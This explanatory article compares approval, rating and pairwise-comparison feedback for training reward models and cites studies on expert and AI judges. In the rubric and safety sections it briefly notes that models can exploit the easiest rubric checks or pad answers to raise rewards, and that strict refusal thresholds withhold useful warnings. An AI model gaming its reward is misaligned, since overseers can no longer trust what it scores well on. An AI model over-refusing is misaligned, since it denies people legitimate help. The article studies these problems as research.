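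Accuracy also depends on which pairs are compared. Shah and colleagues prove that if each item is compared only with its neighbours in a chain, the total squared error grows at least with the cube of the number of items. If every item is compared with one shared reference item, the error grows only with the square, as it does when all pairs are compared. If no chain of comparisons connects two items, they have no common scale. Chatbot evaluators usually compare answers to the same prompt, so only the reward model's ability to generalise links the scores of answers to different prompts.

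### The same experts in both formats

The Mechanical Turk experiments used different people for scoring and comparing, but in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts do both. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five specialists and 50 paintings in each of three genres. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs in each genre on the same qualities and could call a tie.

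| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five experts' rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of a panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| High-, medium- and low-quality trios in the right order | 92% | 86% |
| Pairs that an expert ranked in the same order as the panel | 78.7% | 69.4% |

Comparisons did better on all four measures, and experts agreed more when comparing in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality. Differences in how experts used the scale hurt the ratings. Experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons also depended on a threshold, because experts differed in how similar two paintings had to be for a tie. Some experts never called a tie, and one called ties for about a quarter of the pairs.

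The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7, so hiring more raters could be the better choice. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how consistency improves with panel size if the raters' errors are independent. According to the formula, a rating panel about 1.6 times as large would match the comparisons' correlation of 0.836 in about 11 hours of work. The researchers may also have collected more comparisons than they needed. When they used an AI model's comparisons to plan the study, the rankings stopped improving well before 612 pairs.

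The order of the tasks may have favoured comparisons, since the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them. Most of the measures capture consistency, and experts who share a bias can be consistently wrong.

The ratings supplied an absolute scale, which the comparisons lacked. In each group, Zhao and colleagues chose a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points, or anchors. They then used two statistical methods to convert the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. With anchors, the two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. Some of this agreement was guaranteed because both methods used the same anchors.

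The researchers then tested three kinds of labels in training. An 8-billion-parameter vision model, Qwen3-VL, judged about 3,000 unlabelled paintings, and its judgments became the training data for a copy of itself. Before training, the model's scores had an average correlation of 0.504 with the experts' combined scores. Training on the model's own ratings raised this to 0.557, and training on majority votes from its comparisons raised it to 0.628. Converting the comparisons into graded scores before training on them raised it to 0.709. The researchers had built the experts' combined scores in a similar way, which could have favoured this method, but the three methods ranked in the same order against the experts' plain ratings.

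### Ratings and comparisons in one reward model

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had already combined ratings and comparisons for chatbot answers. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each on a five-point scale. They then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie.

The two formats mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons captured differences too small for the rating scale. The researchers also found that comparisons derived from ratings were poor training data, which fits the Mechanical Turk results.

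Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. The second answers may simply have been better, but people may also favour whatever they read last. A preference for one position shifts every comparison, much as a threshold shifts every verdict:

P(A preferred) = Φ((q_A − q_B + b)/(√2 σ)),

where b is the advantage of A's position. At d′ = 1.5, an advantage of half a noise unit means that the good output wins 92% of the time in the favoured position and 76% in the other. The average is 84%, barely below the unbiased 85.6%, so putting the outputs in random order prevents most of the harm.

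Wang and colleagues used each format to train reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model has to give the better of two answers a higher score.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons without strength | 92.7 |
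| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −m × ln σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the logistic function, r₁ the reward for the preferred answer and r₂ the reward for the other. Using m instead as a gap that the rewards should exceed gave no improvement over plain comparisons. The combination of ratings and weighted comparisons scored highest, but with about 3,000 tasks, differences of less than a point could be due to chance. Ratings alone did as well as comparisons alone, even though the test itself consists of comparisons.

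Annotators could also say that neither answer was valid, an absolute judgment that comparisons alone don't provide. But the researchers excluded these responses, so the reward models were trained without this information.

### Style matters more side by side

A persuasive style can win approvals, ratings and comparisons alike. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that it affects AI judges' comparisons much more than their ratings. They asked four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to compare pairs of chatbot answers. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its factual content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When the judges instead scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference implied by their scores changed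 in only about 9% of cases.

One possible explanation is that the scores are too coarse to register small differences of any kind, which leaves few preferences that could flip. In a second experiment, where both answers followed all of the prompt's formatting instructions, judges gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them directly.

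But coarseness can't explain all the results. Tripathi and colleagues also paired an answer that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or all of them. Comparisons and separate scores both identified the better answer well when the styles were similar. When the worse answer sounded assertive, separate scores remained reliable but comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Reading two answers side by side seems to draw a judge's attention to any differences between them, including ones the judge should ignore.

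The study tested only open models from 2024, not people, so the size of the effect in newer judges or human evaluators is unknown. For tasks with clear criteria, such as following instructions, the results favour separate scores. Comparisons may be better for subjective qualities, as they were for the paintings.

Comparisons can also contradict one another, as when a judge prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Tripathi and colleagues observed this in 10.8% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. The rates for the painting experts ranged from 0.1% to 4.5%. Random choices would produce such a contradiction in 25% of trios, so noise could account for rates like these even if every output has a single, consistent quality.

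### Does the strength of a preference help?

Asking how strongly people preferred an answer helped in HelpSteer2-Preference, but *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that discarding this information can improve a ranking. The proof covers a simple method that adds up the grades from many comparisons, where positive grades favour one item and negative grades favour the other. With enough comparisons, counting only which item won each one produces fewer ranking errors than adding up the grades.

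The proof relies on the strong assumption that the difference in quality between two items affects which one a person prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and everyone is equally likely to give their preference a strength of 1 or 4, whichever item they prefer. With 100 people, the sum of the grades ranks B at least as high as A about 4% of the time, compared with about 3% for a simple count of wins, because the strengths add noise but no information.

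If people instead give stronger answers when the difference in quality is larger, the conclusion can reverse. For two items of nearly equal quality, a comparison with four well-placed grades keeps 88% of the information in the difference between impressions, while a plain choice keeps 64%, so plain choices would need about 39% more comparisons for the same precision. In Wang and colleagues' data, preferences and rating differences have a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that the strength of a preference carries information about quality.

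Xu and colleagues also tested their result on film ratings. They treated the difference between a person's ratings of two films as a graded comparison, and used some people's comparisons to predict which film others would prefer. Counting wins predicted better than adding up the differences. But this test favours counting, because it measures how many people's choices each method predicts correctly. If 60 people slightly prefer one film and 40 strongly prefer another, counting wins predicts more choices correctly, while adding up the differences may rank the other film higher. Which film should rank higher depends on whether strong preferences ought to count for more.

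*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) supports finer grades under a different assumption, which it calls the wisdom of the crowd. Each grade has a value between 0 and 1, and the average value has to match the share of people who would prefer the first answer. If 70% would prefer it, binary labels are 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in 30%. Evaluators who can say "slightly better", with a value of 0.7, could give the same average without that variation. In the experiments, reward models trained on finer feedback were more accurate than those trained on binary choices, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

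Developers can lose much of the benefit of finer grades when they combine them. In the survey of social attitudes by Kagrecha and colleagues, the trained model needed 54% fewer people than a simple average when answers were on an 11-point scale, and 44% fewer on a five-point scale. A simple average estimates the share of people at or below each grade using only whether each person's answer is at or below that grade. A trained model can also learn that one participant is usually harsh, so a mildly negative answer from that person suggests that others will be positive.

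Several major developers collect graded comparisons but reduce them to two or three categories before training a reward model. Using measures of error closer to those used in such training, Kagrecha and colleagues found that a five-point scale reduced the number of answers needed by 29%, and an 11-point scale by 36%. Training the aggregation model takes extra answers. With these included, their example of 10,000 questions with 20 answers each would require 160,000 answers instead of 200,000. They created their yes-or-no data by converting 11-point answers, so the study doesn't show how the same people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

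### Degrees from yes-or-no judgments

Developers can also measure degrees of quality by asking several specific yes-or-no questions about an output and adding up the answers into a single score, called a rubric reward. For a medical answer, the questions might include whether it names the right drug, gives a safe dose and explains when to see a doctor.

Suppose a rubric has ten checks, and that good answers pass each with probability 0.7 and bad answers with probability 0.5. A single check separates the two groups only weakly (d′ = 0.52). If the checks are independent, good answers pass 7 on average and bad answers 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so d′ rises to about 1.3. If each pair of checks has a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because a confident tone influences all of them, d′ rises only to about 0.7. Ten versions of the same question therefore separate good answers from bad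 much less well than ten questions about different things.

A total score also gives group-relative training more differences to learn from. If each answer has a 95% chance of approval, all eight answers in a group are approved 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. With ten independent checks that each have a 95% pass rate, all eight answers get full marks less than 2% of the time. The extra differences are useful only if the checks measure something that matters.

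Adding up the checks can hide a fatal error. An answer that fails only the check for a safe dose scores 9 out of 10, while a safe answer that omits two minor details scores 8. Developers can give the dose check more weight or make passing it a condition for any reward, which brings back a threshold where one is needed. Models can also exploit the easiest checks, much as they can pad an answer with trivial claims under VeriScore.

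Safety training often involves a different yes-or-no decision, whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The threshold is how dangerous a request has to look before the model refuses. No threshold works well for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A lenient threshold allows detailed instructions for making a toxic gas, and a strict one withholds a useful warning.

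In 2025, OpenAI introduced an alternative with GPT-5 called safe-completions training, which grades the safety and helpfulness of the answer, so the model can learn to give a partial answer that leaves out dangerous details. Suppose the reward is the product of the two scores, each between 0 and 1. Detailed instructions might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.20. A refusal might score 0.1 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.10. A warning that names the products but omits quantities might score 0.8 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.80. Training on comply-or-refuse labels does not encourage this third answer. OpenAI reported that the new method made the model more helpful and its remaining safety failures less severe. The grader still has to recognise which details are dangerous, and one with low sensitivity would reward partial answers that include them.

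### The three formats compared

| | Approval | Graded rating | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Whether an output meets the evaluator's standard | An absolute level, with several degrees of quality | Which output is better, including small differences between two good or two bad outputs |
| What it loses | Differences between outputs on the same side of the threshold | Differences within a grade and beyond the ends of the scale | Whether either output is acceptable, and the size of large differences |
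| What it costs | One output and one click, which users may supply for free | One output, a finer decision and some effort to keep raters' scales consistent | Two outputs, usually for the same prompt, and many pairs for a full ranking |
| Main sources of bias | Thresholds that vary with the evaluator, the base rate of faults and the payoffs | Differences in severity and in the use of extreme grades | The order of the outputs, irrelevant differences in style and, where ties are possible, readiness to call one |
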